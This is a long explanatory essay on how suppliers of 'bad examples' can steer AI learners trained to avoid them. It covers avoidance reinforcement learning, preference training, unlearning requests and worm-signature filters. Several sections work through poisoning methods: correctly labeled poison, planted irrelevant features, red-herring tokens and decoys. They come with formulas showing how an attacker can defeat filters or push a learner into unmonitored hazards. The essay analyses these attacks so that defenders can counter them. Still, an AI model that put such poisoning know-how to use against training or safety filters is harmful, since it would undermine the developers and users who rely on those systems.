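# Can a demonstrator of dangerous behavior steer a learner trained to avoid it?

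## How systems are trained on examples of what not to do

Developers train many AI systems partly on examples of bad behavior. They gather spam, recordings of reckless driving, harmful chatbot answers, or facts that a model should no longer repeat, and they adjust the system until it acts differently, flags such material, or can no longer produce it. The examples often come from someone other than the developer, such as a user, a paid tester, another AI model, or an attacker. That supplier gains some influence over the finished system. How much influence is it, and could a supplier choose bad examples so that the system learns other harmful behavior while learning to avoid them?

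A learner trained only on examples of what not to do is like a drawing pupil whose teacher shows only bad drawings and says "not like that". If all the bad drawings are in pencil, the pupil drifts toward paint. If they are all landscapes, the pupil tries portraits. By choosing which bad drawings to show, the teacher can lead the pupil almost anywhere, even if every drawing really is bad. A pupil who also has a book of good drawings is much harder to lead. Much of what follows therefore depends on whether the learner also has examples of good behavior, and who provided them.

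### The basic terms

A *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action a system could take in each situation. Actions include a robot's movements and a chatbot's replies. The *demonstrator* is the person or system that supplies examples of bad behavior, and the *learner* is the model or agent that developers train to avoid that behavior. A *bad example* may be a trajectory (a recorded sequence of situations, with or without the actions taken), a prompt or an answer.

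*Occupancy* is the share of time a policy spends in each situation, or "state". Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2024), in *UNIQ*, a method for learning from undesirable recordings, use a version that counts pairs of states and actions and gives later moments less weight:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · π(a | s) · Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and P(sₜ = s) is the probability of being in state s at time t. The factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives each later step less weight.

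To compare two occupancies, researchers often use the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution P lies from another, Q. For each outcome, take the logarithm of P's probability divided by Q's, then average those logarithms using P's probabilities as weights. Suppose a household has just two places, a kitchen and a hallway. The demonstrator spends 90% of its time in the kitchen and 10% in the hallway, and the learner splits its time evenly. The divergence of the learner from the demonstrator is

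0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51.

A learner that copied the demonstrator's split exactly would score 0, and one that reversed it, with 10% in the kitchen and 90% in the hallway, would score about 1.76. The measure is also asymmetric, so swapping the demonstrator and learner in the first calculation gives a different answer, 0.37.

If the demonstrator never enters the hallway, any time the learner spends there makes the divergence infinite. *Exploration by Learning Diverse Skills through Successor State Measures* (2024), a paper on agents that learn a range of distinct skills, gives this as the reason not to train a policy directly to maximize such a divergence, since the problem has no well-defined solution. The places a demonstrator avoids therefore matter at least as much as the places it visits when a learner is rewarded for being different.

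### Four ways a bad example enters training

The most literal approach rewards the learner for behaving differently from the demonstrator. *Avoidance Learning Using Observational Reinforcement Learning* (Venuto, Boussioux and colleagues, 2019) added a bonus to an agent's ordinary task reward for keeping its occupancy away from a bad demonstrator's. Ordinary imitation learning instead brings the learner closer to an expert. Hoang and colleagues applied the idea to fixed collections of recordings, with chatbot conversations, driving data and medical treatment records as their motivating cases. More recently, *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) gave the learner a small set of effective but unsafe trajectories, such as drivers running red lights, from which it estimates how unsafe each action is. The learner then copies a much larger general collection as closely as it can while keeping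 that estimate under a limit. The larger collection serves as a *trusted anchor*, something for the learner to stay close to. An anchor can be a set of good examples or a reference model, as long as the demonstrator doesn't control it.

Developers can also label bad examples "harmful" and use them to train a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. Spam filters and the filters that screen chatbot traffic work this way. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic wrote rules for harmless and harmful content, used them to generate synthetic conversations, and trained filters on those conversations. It added a fixed set of benign queries from a contractor to limit wrong refusals. The bad examples shift the boundary between what a classifier lets through and what it blocks, but the classifier does not itself learn to avoid a behavior.

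In preference training, the developer collects two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one "chosen" and the other "rejected". Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a widely used method, scores each answer by how much more probable it is under the model being trained than under a frozen earlier copy, and training widens the gap between the two scores. The gap can widen even while both answers become less probable, an effect known as likelihood displacement. *Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that training often pushes the model away from rejected answers more strongly than it pulls the model toward chosen ones. The rejected answer may come from the learner itself. For safety training, the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes pairs in which a refusal is chosen over the model's own ordinary response. The rejected answer may also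 come from another model. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) reports using a dataset in which Qwen3-32B supplied the chosen reasoning and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B supplied all the rejected reasoning.

The last route is *machine unlearning*, which means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. The direct method, analyzed in *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025), adjusts the model to increase its error on that data. Practical methods usually add a term to preserve performance on the data worth keeping. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, write the general objective as a forget loss plus λ times a retain loss, where λ sets the weight of the retain loss. The demonstrator here is whoever requests the unlearning. European data protection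 law gives individuals a right to have personal data erased, and Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Anchors to Supervision*, point out that most existing methods rely on the person making the request to supply the material to be forgotten.

### Why "avoid this" carries less information than "do this"

Suppose a task allows 1,000 behaviors, all equally plausible at the start, and only one is right. Showing the learner the right one conveys about 10 bits of information, while showing it a wrong one leaves 999 candidates and conveys about 0.0014 bits. The learner would have to see all 999 wrong behaviors to identify the right one by elimination. Until then, which of the remaining behaviors it adopts depends on the task reward, the anchor, or accidents of training. But if there are only two behaviors, ruling one out leaves only the other, so the demonstrator determines the outcome.

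Real learners do better than this arithmetic suggests because they generalize from one recorded crash to similar ones. But the learner has to guess what counts as similar, and the example rarely makes that clear. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026), a dissertation on learning from demonstrations, notes that a failed attempt often consists of correct behavior interrupted by one local mistake, while earlier methods typically train the learner to avoid every step equally. If a driver signals, keeps to the lane, and then runs a red light, training a learner to avoid the whole recording also makes it somewhat less likely to signal.

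Developers can specify what is still allowed alongside what is prohibited. *Tell Robot What Not to Do* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) did this for robots that follow spoken commands. It took instructions such as putting any food except the chips on a plate, and paired each with the readings it allows (the hamburger, the fries) and the one it excludes. In simulation, the robot model π0.5's success rate on such instructions rose from 2.6% to 88.45%. The low starting score mostly reflects how rarely these models see "not" in training, so it doesn't measure how little a prohibition conveys. The remedy is more relevant here because it spelled out what remained permitted. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a chatbot filter, similarly argues that a list of harmful categories labels data without defining the boundary of what is harmful, because topics like violence or self-harm also have legitimate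 uses. The filter's written rules therefore name the contexts to preserve, such as journalism and victim support.

### What a demonstrator can control

Security researchers call the hostile version of this *data poisoning*, which means supplying training data chosen to make the trained model fail in a way the supplier wants. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against computer worm detectors, and 2008, against spam filters. Its taxonomy separates control over training data from control over labels. In "clean-label" poisoning, the attacker can insert examples but doesn't control how the developer labels them. A finer distinction helps with bad examples. Suppose a demonstrator wants a chatbot's filter to block harmless questions about a lawful medicine.

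A demonstrator who controls only the **selection** of examples submits real prompts that are all harmful and correctly labeled, but chooses ones that happen to mention the medicine. An auditor who checks this *correctly labeled poison* one prompt at a time will find nothing wrong, because only the choice of examples is misleading.

A demonstrator who can **add irrelevant features** can insert the medicine's name into harmful prompts that don't need it. The labels are still correct, but the name now predicts the label, so the learner may treat the name as what makes a prompt harmful.

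Such features can also be habits of style that nobody planted. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) studies preference data in which one fixed model writes all the chosen answers and another writes all the rejected ones. If a stylistic habit appears in a share p of the chosen answers and a share q of the rejected ones, and the two models write independently, then a guesser who looks only at that habit identifies the chosen answer with probability ½ + ½|p − q|. If one model used bullet points in 80% of its answers and the other in 20%, the guesser would be right 80% of the time without considering quality, and collecting more data from the same two models would not weaken the pattern. On math word problems, a simple classifier that saw only formatting told chosen from rejected answers with an AUROC of 83% for one pair of models and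 100% for another, where 50% is guessing.

A small model gained 4.8 points on average when trained on the original preference data, which drew on many models and a judge, but lost 0.14 points on average when single pairs of models wrote the answers. Curci and colleagues did not remove the formatting and retrain, so the evidence linking the habits to the lower scores is indirect. They did find that drawing on more models without a judge, which should weaken the shortcut, raised average scores for three of the four models they trained.

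Power over **labels** is the strongest of the three. If the demonstrator gets an ordinary question about the medicine's dosage marked as harmful, the learner trains directly against the behavior the demonstrator wanted to remove. In unlearning, a request can have the same effect as a false label. The network-security threat model in *Correlation-Guided Fast Machine Unlearning via Hessian Analysis* (2026) includes an attacker who asks for the removal of benign data points. Li, Zhang and colleagues worry that requesters could include other users' data in the material to forget, since the provider has trouble checking for this.

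### Hostile and careless demonstrators

*Steering* here means that a hostile demonstrator chooses bad examples to bring about a particular outcome. A careless demonstrator can also leave a pattern in its examples without intending any outcome, as the model that wrote the rejected answers in the preference experiments did. The learner has no access to motives, so it responds to the pattern in both cases. Li, Zhu and colleagues describe this overlap for forget requests, where an attacker can choose entities whose removal also damages knowledge about another entity, and an innocent user can do the same by accident.

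The distinction between deliberate attacks and careless errors matters more for defense. An attacker can search for the most damaging examples and change tactics when the developer catches on. Careless errors aren't chosen to do damage, and random ones tend to cancel out. But systematic errors can add up to harm that nobody intended, so a harmful result is weak evidence of a harmful intention.

### Four questions for every case

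The same four questions apply to a grid-world agent, a spam filter and a request to forget.

1. What does the demonstrator control: the selection of bad examples, their irrelevant features, their labels, or some mixture?
2. What does training push the learner away from? This can differ from what the trainer had in mind, as with the driver who signals before running the light.
3. Where does the learner land? The answer depends on the task reward and on any trusted anchor as well as on the bad examples.
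4. Would the trainer notice?

The last question depends partly on what the trainer measures. Some situations and behaviors fall in an *unmodeled region*, where neither the reward nor the tests detect harm, and a learner can end up there with excellent scores. Averages help to hide the problem. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that an improved filter refused only 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of real traffic. That is a very good rate, but it would barely change if the filter blocked every question on a topic that almost nobody asks about. The gap can be even clearer in unlearning. According to Li, Zhu and colleagues, standard verification checks only whether the model has lost the information the requester named, while the model often still gives fluent but wrong answers about the entity affected as a side effect.

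## An agent rewarded for keeping away from a bad demonstrator

In the objective that Venuto and colleagues gave their agent, the bonus for avoiding the demonstrator is a KL divergence:

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ + β · KL(learner's occupancy ‖ demonstrator's occupancy) ]

Here rₜ is the task reward at step t, and β sets how much task reward one unit of divergence is worth. At β = 0 the agent ignores the demonstrator. As β grows, the agent gives up more task reward to diverge from the demonstrator.

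The agent needs only the states the demonstrator visited, so video of a bad driver would be enough, without any record of steering or braking. Nobody has to label which states are dangerous. But this gives the agent an incentive to avoid every state the demonstrator visited, and the incentive grows with the time the demonstrator spent there.

### Lava, sidewalks and mazes

The first tests used small grids with lava in some cells. An agent that reaches the goal earns a reward between 0.1 and 1, depending on its speed. Stepping into lava or running out of time ends the episode with no reward. Venuto and colleagues trained demonstrators to walk into the lava, in some cases using a separate demonstrator for each lava cell, and sampled 100 trajectories from them. They then trained learners with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, from 20 random initializations on each grid.

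The bonus mostly made learning faster. On the grid where it helped most, the agent needed about 304,000 frames to succeed 85% of the time, against 972,000 for plain PPO. On two lava-crossing grids, it needed only 3% to 5% fewer frames. On a grid of thin hallways, the simpler of two ways to estimate occupancy made learning 36% slower. These figures are for the best settings found on each grid. The bonus also led to policies that stayed about one cell further from the lava.

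The method worked best when the lava was in a separate area, such as a room with one entrance. On some grids the agent had to follow the demonstrator's path before turning off toward the goal, and Venuto and colleagues adjusted β until the agent diverged enough from the demonstrator but still reached the goal. So even a demonstrator that isn't trying to steer the agent can hinder it when its path overlaps with the right route.

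A second version handles agents that see the world through a camera. The same spot looks different from every angle, which makes it impractical to tabulate the time spent in each state. Venuto and colleagues instead trained a network on the demonstrator's images to estimate a "pseudocount" N(x), roughly how many times the demonstrator has seen something like image x. At every step the learner then earns a bonus of

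β / √N(x).

The agent earns the largest bonus for views the demonstrator never saw. It earns β for a view with a pseudocount of 1 and β/10 for one with a pseudocount of 100.

Venuto and colleagues tried this in three simulated 3D worlds. In *Sidewalk*, the demonstrator walks into or along the street. In *FourRooms*, it goes to a yellow box when the goal is a red one. In *TMaze*, where a corridor splits into two halls, it goes to the hall without the goal. Agents with the bonus succeeded more often and learned faster, and for some initializations only the agent with the bonus learned the task. They urged caution about these gains because the results depended on the choice of random seeds. They also noted that the street covers the whole left side of the *Sidewalk* world, so an agent that avoids it has little left to search.

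*TMaze* is the extreme case of that because it has only two halls. If the demonstrator had walked to the goal every time, the reward for avoiding it would have pushed the learner toward the empty hall, and only the task reward would have countered that.

Venuto and colleagues trained the demonstrators to behave badly by rewarding them for reaching the lava or the street. The demonstrators' rewards did not depend on where the learner went, and the researchers never trained one to mislead it.

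### Three routes past the lava

An invented example, much simpler than these grids, shows what a misleading demonstrator could do. On each trip, an agent takes one of three routes. The first runs into lava and earns a task reward of 0. The second is safe and earns 1. The third crosses thin ice and earns 0.9, because it is slightly slower than the safe route and the trainer didn't think to include the chance of falling through, which makes the ice an unmodeled region.

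The KL divergence is convex in the learner's probabilities. A mixture of routes therefore never scores higher than the best single route in the mixture, and the best policy takes one route every time. If the demonstrator takes that route on a share q of its trips, the learner's divergence is ln(1/q), so the route is worth

task reward − β · ln q.

Take two demonstrators, A and B, and set β to 0.1.

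| | Lava | Safe route | Thin ice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| A's share of trips | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Value to a learner avoiding A | 0.01 | **1.30** | 1.20 |
| B's share of trips | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Value to a learner avoiding B | 0.01 | 1.24 | **1.36** |

A learner avoiding A takes the safe route at any β, because the safe route and the ice get the same bonus. A learner avoiding B goes onto the ice. The ice's bonus exceeds the safe route's by β · ln(0.09/0.01), or about 2.2β, which outweighs the 0.1 difference in task reward once β exceeds about 0.046.

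Both demonstrators go into the lava on 90% of their trips, so anyone who reviewed the recordings would agree that both are bad. B differs from A only in taking the safe route instead of the ice on four trips out of a hundred. The trainer is right that the demonstrator is bad but still gets the wrong result, as with a spam filter trained on correctly labeled poison.

How strongly the demonstrator must favor the safe route depends on β. The learner crosses the ice whenever ln(safe share / ice share) is greater than 0.1/β. At β = 0.01, the demonstrator would need to make about 22,000 safe trips for every trip over the ice. At β = 1, a ratio of 1.11 is enough, so the demonstrator could split its remaining trips into 5.3% safe and 4.7% over the ice and still send the learner onto the ice.

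At that setting, the learner can end up choosing the ice even if the demonstrator isn't hostile. Suppose A really does divide its trips 90/5/5, and the trainer estimates the shares by counting 100 recorded trips. In about 44% of such samples, the safe route turns up more often than the ice by chance, and in nearly all of those the learner chooses the ice.

The trainer might not notice the problem. The learner's combined score is higher on the ice than on the safe route (1.36 against 1.24), and so is its divergence from the bad demonstrator (4.6 against 2.4), which the trainer might well read as a measure of safety. Only the task score is lower, at 0.9 instead of 1, and a trainer who wanted a cautious agent may accept that as a result of caution.

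The example leaves out that, in real training, a learner that improves in small steps can settle on a route that isn't the best available. The route it settles on therefore depends on its starting point as well as on the demonstrator's shares.

### Capping the bonus

B succeeds partly because the divergence has no upper limit, so a small enough share for the ice can outweigh any difference in task reward. An obvious fix is to cap the bonus. Suppose the trainer pays each route a bonus of

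β · min(ln(1/q), C),

where C is the cap. The bonus now lies between 0, for a route the demonstrator always takes, and βC. The demonstrator can therefore shift the comparison between two routes by at most βC. If one route's task reward is lower than another's by more than βC, no choice of bad examples can make the learner prefer it. Steering works only between routes whose task rewards differ by less than that.

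With β = 0.1 and C = 3, the cap is 0.3. The demonstrator can't steer the learner into the lava, because the lava's task reward is a full point below the safe route's. It can still steer the learner onto the ice, which is only 0.1 behind, but not with B's shares, which now make the ice worth 1.20 and the safe route 1.24. To make the ice worth more, the demonstrator must take the safe route on more than 13.5% of its trips, which leaves less than 86.5% for lava. Shares of 80/19/1 would be enough. The cap therefore forces the demonstrator to behave somewhat better to mislead the learner, and a trainer who accepts only demonstrators that are bad at least 90% of the time would exclude it.

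The bonus can add up to much more if the trainer gives it at every step instead of once per trip. With a discount factor of 0.99, which Venuto and colleagues used on their grids, a cap of βC per step allows a total of up to 100βC over a long episode. Their image-based bonus is given at every step, and its formula has no upper limit. The weight that worked best was 0.1 and finishing the task earned at most 1, so ten steps among views with a pseudocount of 1 would earn as much reward as reaching the goal. Their agents did learn to reach the goal, so the bonus evidently didn't outweigh the task reward there, but the formula allows it to.

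The larger weakness is that a cap protects only the reward the trainer wrote down. If the trainer had rated the ice at 1, the same as the safe route, the gap between them would be zero, and any cap above zero would let the demonstrator decide which route the learner takes. If the ice were also faster, the learner would cross it even without a demonstrator.

### Learning from bad trajectories alone

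All this assumes a task reward that at least directs the learner toward the goal. *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2023) analyzes the case where the learner has only trajectories. Its method sorts trajectories into good and bad by total reward and by a safety cost, then trains a policy to make the good ones more likely and the bad ones less likely. A weight λ sets how much the good ones count.

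The optimal policy is guaranteed to stay within the cost limit and earn at least as much expected reward as the starting policy if three conditions hold: λ is above zero, the bad set contains trajectories that earn no more than average and break the cost limit, and a policy can rule those trajectories out while keeping the relative odds of the rest. At λ = 0, when the learner has only bad trajectories, the optimal policy still obeys the cost limit but is no longer guaranteed to earn as much as the starting policy.

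The reason is that any policy that gives the bad trajectories zero probability is then optimal. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can follow four paths, worth 3, 4, 5 and 3, and its starting policy earns 3.5 on average. One of the paths worth 3 breaks the cost limit. Removing it and keeping the relative odds of the others raises the average to 3.6. But a learner trained only to avoid that path could follow the other path worth 3 every time, which satisfies the training objective perfectly but earns only 3, less than it did at the start.

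Hoang and colleagues also had to limit the reward for avoidance to a finite range, because otherwise the learner could improve its score forever by making a bad trajectory less and less likely. They added the limit for numerical stability, but it has some of the same effect as the cap above.

In experiments on two simulated robot tasks, the version that used both good and bad trajectories did better than the versions that used only one kind. The bad trajectories came from the agent's own attempts, so no outsider chose them.

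### UNIQ and the pool of other recordings

Later methods need neither a written task reward nor further practice in the environment. UNIQ (Hoang and colleagues, 2024) starts from a set of undesired recordings and a larger unlabeled pool that mixes good and bad behavior. It searches for a reward function that scores the undesired recordings low, together with a policy that achieves high reward under that function. Hoang and colleagues proved that this amounts to maximizing a statistical distance between the learner's occupancy and that of the undesired recordings, so it belongs to the same family as the 2019 objective. Their follow-up, *No Experts, No Problem* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2025), explicitly presents the setting as one with no expert data.

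The UNIQ experiments used simulated robots that move to targets or press buttons while avoiding hazards. At the middle difficulty level, the pool held 400 safe recordings and 1,600 unsafe ones. On a task with a simple robot and movable goals, UNIQ's safety cost was 27.1, compared with 45.8 for the best of five other methods. On the button task, the scores were 19.1 and 113.2.

But UNIQ's return on the button task was only 10.3, while the others earned between 28 and 30. Hoang and colleagues explain that avoiding undesired actions left no high-return options. This explains most of the shortfall, since the safe policy behind the good recordings averaged only 15.6. UNIQ earned about a third less than that policy, so it seems to have avoided more than it needed to. A trainer using such a method learns to expect a large drop in return when the agent acts safely, so a drop from 1 to 0.9, as on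 the thin ice, would hardly stand out.

The pool also limits what the learner can learn to do. In its last step, UNIQ builds the policy by copying actions from the pool, giving more weight to those with higher estimated value. If no recording in the pool shows an agent crossing thin ice, the learner has no such crossing to copy. Hoang and colleagues argue that in theory the pool's quality doesn't affect the training outcome, because a correction accounts for how the pool differs from the undesired set. In practice, the copying step still depends on what the pool contains. When a pool is four-fifths unsafe, as theirs was, the bad examples could influence which of many unsafe behaviors the learner copies.

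Two methods from a group at IIT Madras use a pool in a similar way. In *SafeMIL*, Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2025) trained a model to estimate which actions are risky by comparing groups of bad trajectories with groups from the pool. The learner then copies the pool's trajectories, giving less weight to those with a higher estimated risk. Burnwal et al. suggest vehicle accidents and toxic content that chatbot users report as natural sources of bad examples. The second source would let any user act as a demonstrator and choose which exchanges to report.

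A demonstrator might be able to exploit the way OSIL, the later of the two, learns to estimate risk. Burnwal and colleagues train its risk model to represent nearby steps of the same trajectory similarly, which helps it learn from few examples. As a result, the model could overestimate the risk of a safe action next to an unsafe one, such as signaling before running a red light. They didn't test for this effect, which other recordings of drivers signaling safely should weaken.

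### What a trusted anchor changes

A pool of unknown quality is a weak anchor. With a set of demonstrations known to be good, the trainer can reward distance from the bad ones and closeness to the good ones at the same time. Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, combine the two in one objective, which the learner tries to make as small as possible:

KL(learner ‖ good) − α · KL(learner ‖ bad).

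The objective is convex as long as α is at most 1, even though subtracting one convex function from another generally produces a difficult optimization problem, with many false solutions where a learner can get stuck. If d is the learner's occupancy, each divergence is Σ d ln d plus a part that is linear in d. The objective is therefore (1 − α) · Σ d ln d plus a linear part, which is convex because Σ d ln d is convex and 1 − α is not negative. *DualCOIL*, the version presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, summarizes the result as convexity when expert demonstrations outweigh undesirable ones.

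"Outweigh" refers to the weight α, not to the amount of data. In the standard simulated-robot tests, Hoang and colleagues used one labeled good trajectory, ten labeled bad ones, and a large unlabeled set. Across 18 combinations of task and data, where an expert usually scores around 100, the average score was 94.1 with the bad trajectories and 78.8 without them. Bad examples evidently help when a good one is there to set the direction. In the running and walking tasks, the bad trajectories came from random or half-trained policies, which again had no aim of their own.

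An anchor of this kind makes B's job much harder. Suppose the trainer also has recordings of careful travelers who take the safe route on 98% of trips and the other two routes on 1% each. The learner now loses κ times its divergence from the careful travelers, with κ = 0.2, and still gains β = 0.1 times its divergence from the bad demonstrator. This corresponds to α = 0.5. The learner prefers the ice only if

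β · ln(bad demonstrator's safe share / its ice share) > 0.1 + κ · ln(good travelers' safe share / their ice share).

The anchor raises the right-hand side from 0.1 to about 1.02, while B's nine-to-one ratio gives only 0.22 on the left. Because κ is larger than β, the best policy is now a mixture of routes instead of a single one, and the learner crosses the ice on about 0.03% of its trips. For the learner to favor the ice, the demonstrator would need to make about 26,000 safe trips for each trip over the ice.

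Unlike a cap, the careful travelers can also protect the learner from a danger that the reward omits. They avoid the ice for reasons nobody wrote down, and the learner learns from them to avoid it too. But if they cross the ice as often as they take the safe route, perhaps because they have been lucky so far, the last term is zero and the demonstrator again has to overcome a gap of only 0.1.

How far does closeness to an anchor protect a learner in general? Burnwal and colleagues prove a bound for OSIL:

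J(learner) ≥ J(pool) − (2ε / (1 − γ)) · √(max KL)

J is expected total reward, ε is the most that a single action can change that total compared with the policy's usual choice, and max KL is the largest divergence between the pool's choices and the learner's in any state. The bound holds whichever reward J measures, including an unwritten one that accounts for the danger of the ice.

The bound is loose. At γ = 0.99, it guarantees a loss under ε only if the divergence stays below 0.000025 in every state, and ε is large for a danger like drowning. OSIL's training also controls only the average divergence over states in the pool, because controlling the maximum is impractical. The average can stay small even if the learner behaves very differently in a few rarely visited states.

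The direction of the divergence also matters. OSIL measures it from the pool to the learner. If the learner gives 1% probability in some state to an action the pool never takes, and otherwise matches the pool, the divergence in that state is only about 0.01. It would be infinite if measured from the learner to the pool, as in the three-route example.

Even the stricter direction depends on the anchor being the trusted people's actual behavior. Developers often use a model trained to imitate that behavior instead, because they can't query the trusted people at every step. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) shows that staying close to such an imitation doesn't ensure staying close to the people it imitates. An imitator that handles probabilities properly has to be uncertain in unfamiliar situations, so it gives some probability to actions the trusted people would never take. Suppose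 the careful travelers never cross the ice, but their imitator, with too few recordings to be sure, gives the ice a 5% chance and the safe route 94%. Using the real travelers as the anchor would rule out the ice completely, but with their imitator as the anchor, the bad demonstrator can get the learner onto the ice with a ratio of about 960 to one.

### No test of a strategic demonstrator

No published experiment seems to have tested an avoidance learner against a strategic demonstrator. Hoang and colleagues trained UNIQ with between 25 and 500 undesired trajectories and found that more of them generally lowered the safety cost. They also warned that poorly curated examples could teach harmful behavior and that malicious actors could misuse the method, but they tested neither. The claim that bad examples can steer such an agent therefore rests on the mathematics of its objective, and nobody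 knows how often this would work on a trained network.

The experiment wouldn't be hard to run on the 2019 grids. One could hold the demonstrator's time in the lava fixed, vary where it walks the rest of the time, and record where the learner ends up. Choosing those walks to give the learner a particular policy would be a form of policy teaching.

The closest existing work concerns learners that imitate. *Divide and Repair* (Dasgupta, 2023) considers an adversary who alters parts of correct demonstrations so that a learner copying them fails. The defense cuts each demonstration into equal parts and compares each part with demonstrations known to be clean, measuring the overlap in occupancy and the distance between the two paths. A classifier decides which parts to accept. A part that fails the comparison can still be accepted if it earns nearly as much reward as the clean version, or more,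 since it may show a new and better way to do the task. In a spacecraft-landing game, this defense kept the altered demonstrations from degrading the learner's performance.

An avoidance learner needs the opposite check. Its trainer asked for wrong moves, so the suspicious parts are those where a supposedly bad demonstrator behaves well, as B does on its nine safe trips. A trainer could compare the bad recordings with clean ones and remove the parts that match. In the three-route example, that would leave B with 90 trips into lava and one over the ice. With the bonus capped at C = 3, the safe route and the ice would then both earn the maximum bonus, and the safe route would score higher by the original 0.1. The check requires clean recordings that include the safe route, from someone other than the demonstrator.

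## Worm, spam and virus filters trained on attackers' own samples

Security filters had strategic demonstrators long before anyone built a filter for chatbots. A filter against worms, spam or viruses learns from captured samples, and attackers write most of those samples. Such a filter can fail by missing an attack or by blocking something harmless.

### How Polygraph built a signature

A worm is a program that spreads by itself, sending other computers messages that exploit a flaw in their software. In the early 2000s defenders blocked worms with *signatures*, byte patterns that a network filter looks for in incoming traffic. Experts wrote these by hand, typically hours or days after a worm appeared. The first systems to generate signatures automatically looked for one long string that every copy of a worm shared. A *polymorphic* worm defeats them by encrypting itself differently for each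 victim, so its copies share no long string.

*Polygraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2005) relies on the few bytes that such a worm can't vary because the flaw it exploits requires them, such as protocol keywords or the memory address that redirects the victim's program. Newsome and colleagues examined more than fifteen flaws and found that nearly all required such bytes. Their system keeps one pool of suspicious messages and another of normal traffic. In its simplest version, it extracts every short byte string, or "token", that appears in all the suspicious messages. These tokens form the signature, and the filter blocks a message only if it contains all of them.

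The signature for a polymorphic version of the Lion worm, which attacked domain name servers, had two tokens. In a million normal requests, one token appeared in 0.0023% and the other in 0.33%. No normal request contained both, and the signature caught every copy of the worm.

Polygraph needed three captured copies of the worm to produce a working signature. With only two, the signature missed every new copy, because two messages full of random bytes share some tokens by coincidence and the signature required those as well. A worm's author can plant such shared tokens on purpose, since Polygraph requires whatever its samples have in common.

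### The malicious teacher

Newsome, Karp and Song (2006), in *Paragraph*, pointed out that a worm filter has a "malicious teacher", whereas learning theory usually assumes that examples come from indifferent nature or a helpful teacher. They showed that the attacker can obstruct learning without any mislabeled samples, by adding irrelevant features to real copies of the worm.

*Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, by Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, described a more powerful attacker than this one in the same year. The attacker's worm sent a decoy with each copy of itself. The decoy shared some random bytes with that copy but lacked the bytes that exploit the flaw, so it entered the suspicious pool under a false label. Polygraph then tended to group each copy with its decoy instead of with other copies. When half the pool was decoys, Polygraph no longer reliably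 produced useful signatures, although it had tolerated pools with 80% ordinary noise. A defender can often keep such decoys out by running each message against a monitored server and accepting only those that take it over. That check doesn't stop the attack in *Paragraph*, because all of its samples are real worms.

The attacker chooses α irrelevant features, or "red herrings", and puts each one in each copy of the worm with probability p. The defender captures s copies.

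1. A given red herring appears in all s copies with probability p^s, so about αp^s of them enter the signature.
2. A new copy contains all of those with probability p^(αp^s).
3. If it lacks even one, the filter misses it. The expected miss rate is therefore

1 − p^(α p^s).

If p is low, few red herrings survive into the signature. If p is high, nearly every new copy contains the ones that do. To find the best value in between, write the second probability as exp(α · p^s · ln p). The exponent is lowest, and the miss rate highest, when ln p = −1/s, or p = e^(−1/s). Then p^s is 1/e, and the miss rate is

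1 − exp(−α / (e s)).

Newsome and colleagues tested the attack with a real exploit against a small web server. The exploit already needed 800 bytes of padding, and they turned these into 400 two-byte red herrings, which added nothing to the worm's length. They then built signatures from varying numbers of copies and tried each signature on 1,000 new ones. The miss rates matched the formula, which gives these values for α = 400:

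| Chance of including each red herring | 10 copies captured | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.9 | about 100% | 0.1% | about 0% |
| p = 0.995 | 85% | 70% | 1.3% |
| p = 0.999 | 33% | 30% | 14% |
| Best p for that number of copies | about 100% | 77% | 14% |

Once s is large, the highest possible miss rate is roughly α/(e s), so the defender has to capture twice as many copies to halve it. Reducing it to 1% would take about 14,600 copies, compared with three when nobody interferes. The defender's one advantage is that the attacker has to choose p in advance, so an attacker who prepares for 10 copies gains almost nothing against a defender who has 100.

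Testing the signature on the two pools would not reveal the problem. The signature matches every captured copy by construction, and the extra tokens only make it less likely to match normal traffic. The defender would see no misses and hardly any false alarms until new copies of the worm got through.

A defender can respond by updating the signature with every new copy, but Newsome and colleagues designed a second attack that exploits this. At first, every copy of the worm contains all 400 red herrings. Once the signature is in use, the worm drops one of them, and the filter misses the new copies until the defender captures one and updates the signature. The worm then drops another. The defender needs 400 updates to remove all the red herrings from the signature, though the worm has to detect each update.

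Newsome and colleagues modeled how far a worm spreads among a million vulnerable computers before the filter stops it. Their defender watches 1,000 of the internet's 4.3 billion addresses and distributes each new signature instantly. If the worm picks addresses at random and the filter misses it, it infects about 0.1% of the remaining vulnerable computers for every copy the defender captures. An ordinary polymorphic worm, stopped after five captures, infects 4,990 computers. A worm that drops its red herrings one by one infects 330,000, and one that includes each red herring with probability 0.999 infects 305,000.

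Hamsa, a competing system, uses a less demanding learner that stops adding tokens to a signature once the signature causes few enough false alarms. At p = 0.995 and 100 captured copies, Hamsa missed 5% of new copies, while Polygraph missed 70%.

### How many mistakes an attacker can force

*Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries* (Venkataraman, Blum and Song, 2008) proves that no algorithm of this general kind can avoid the problem altogether.

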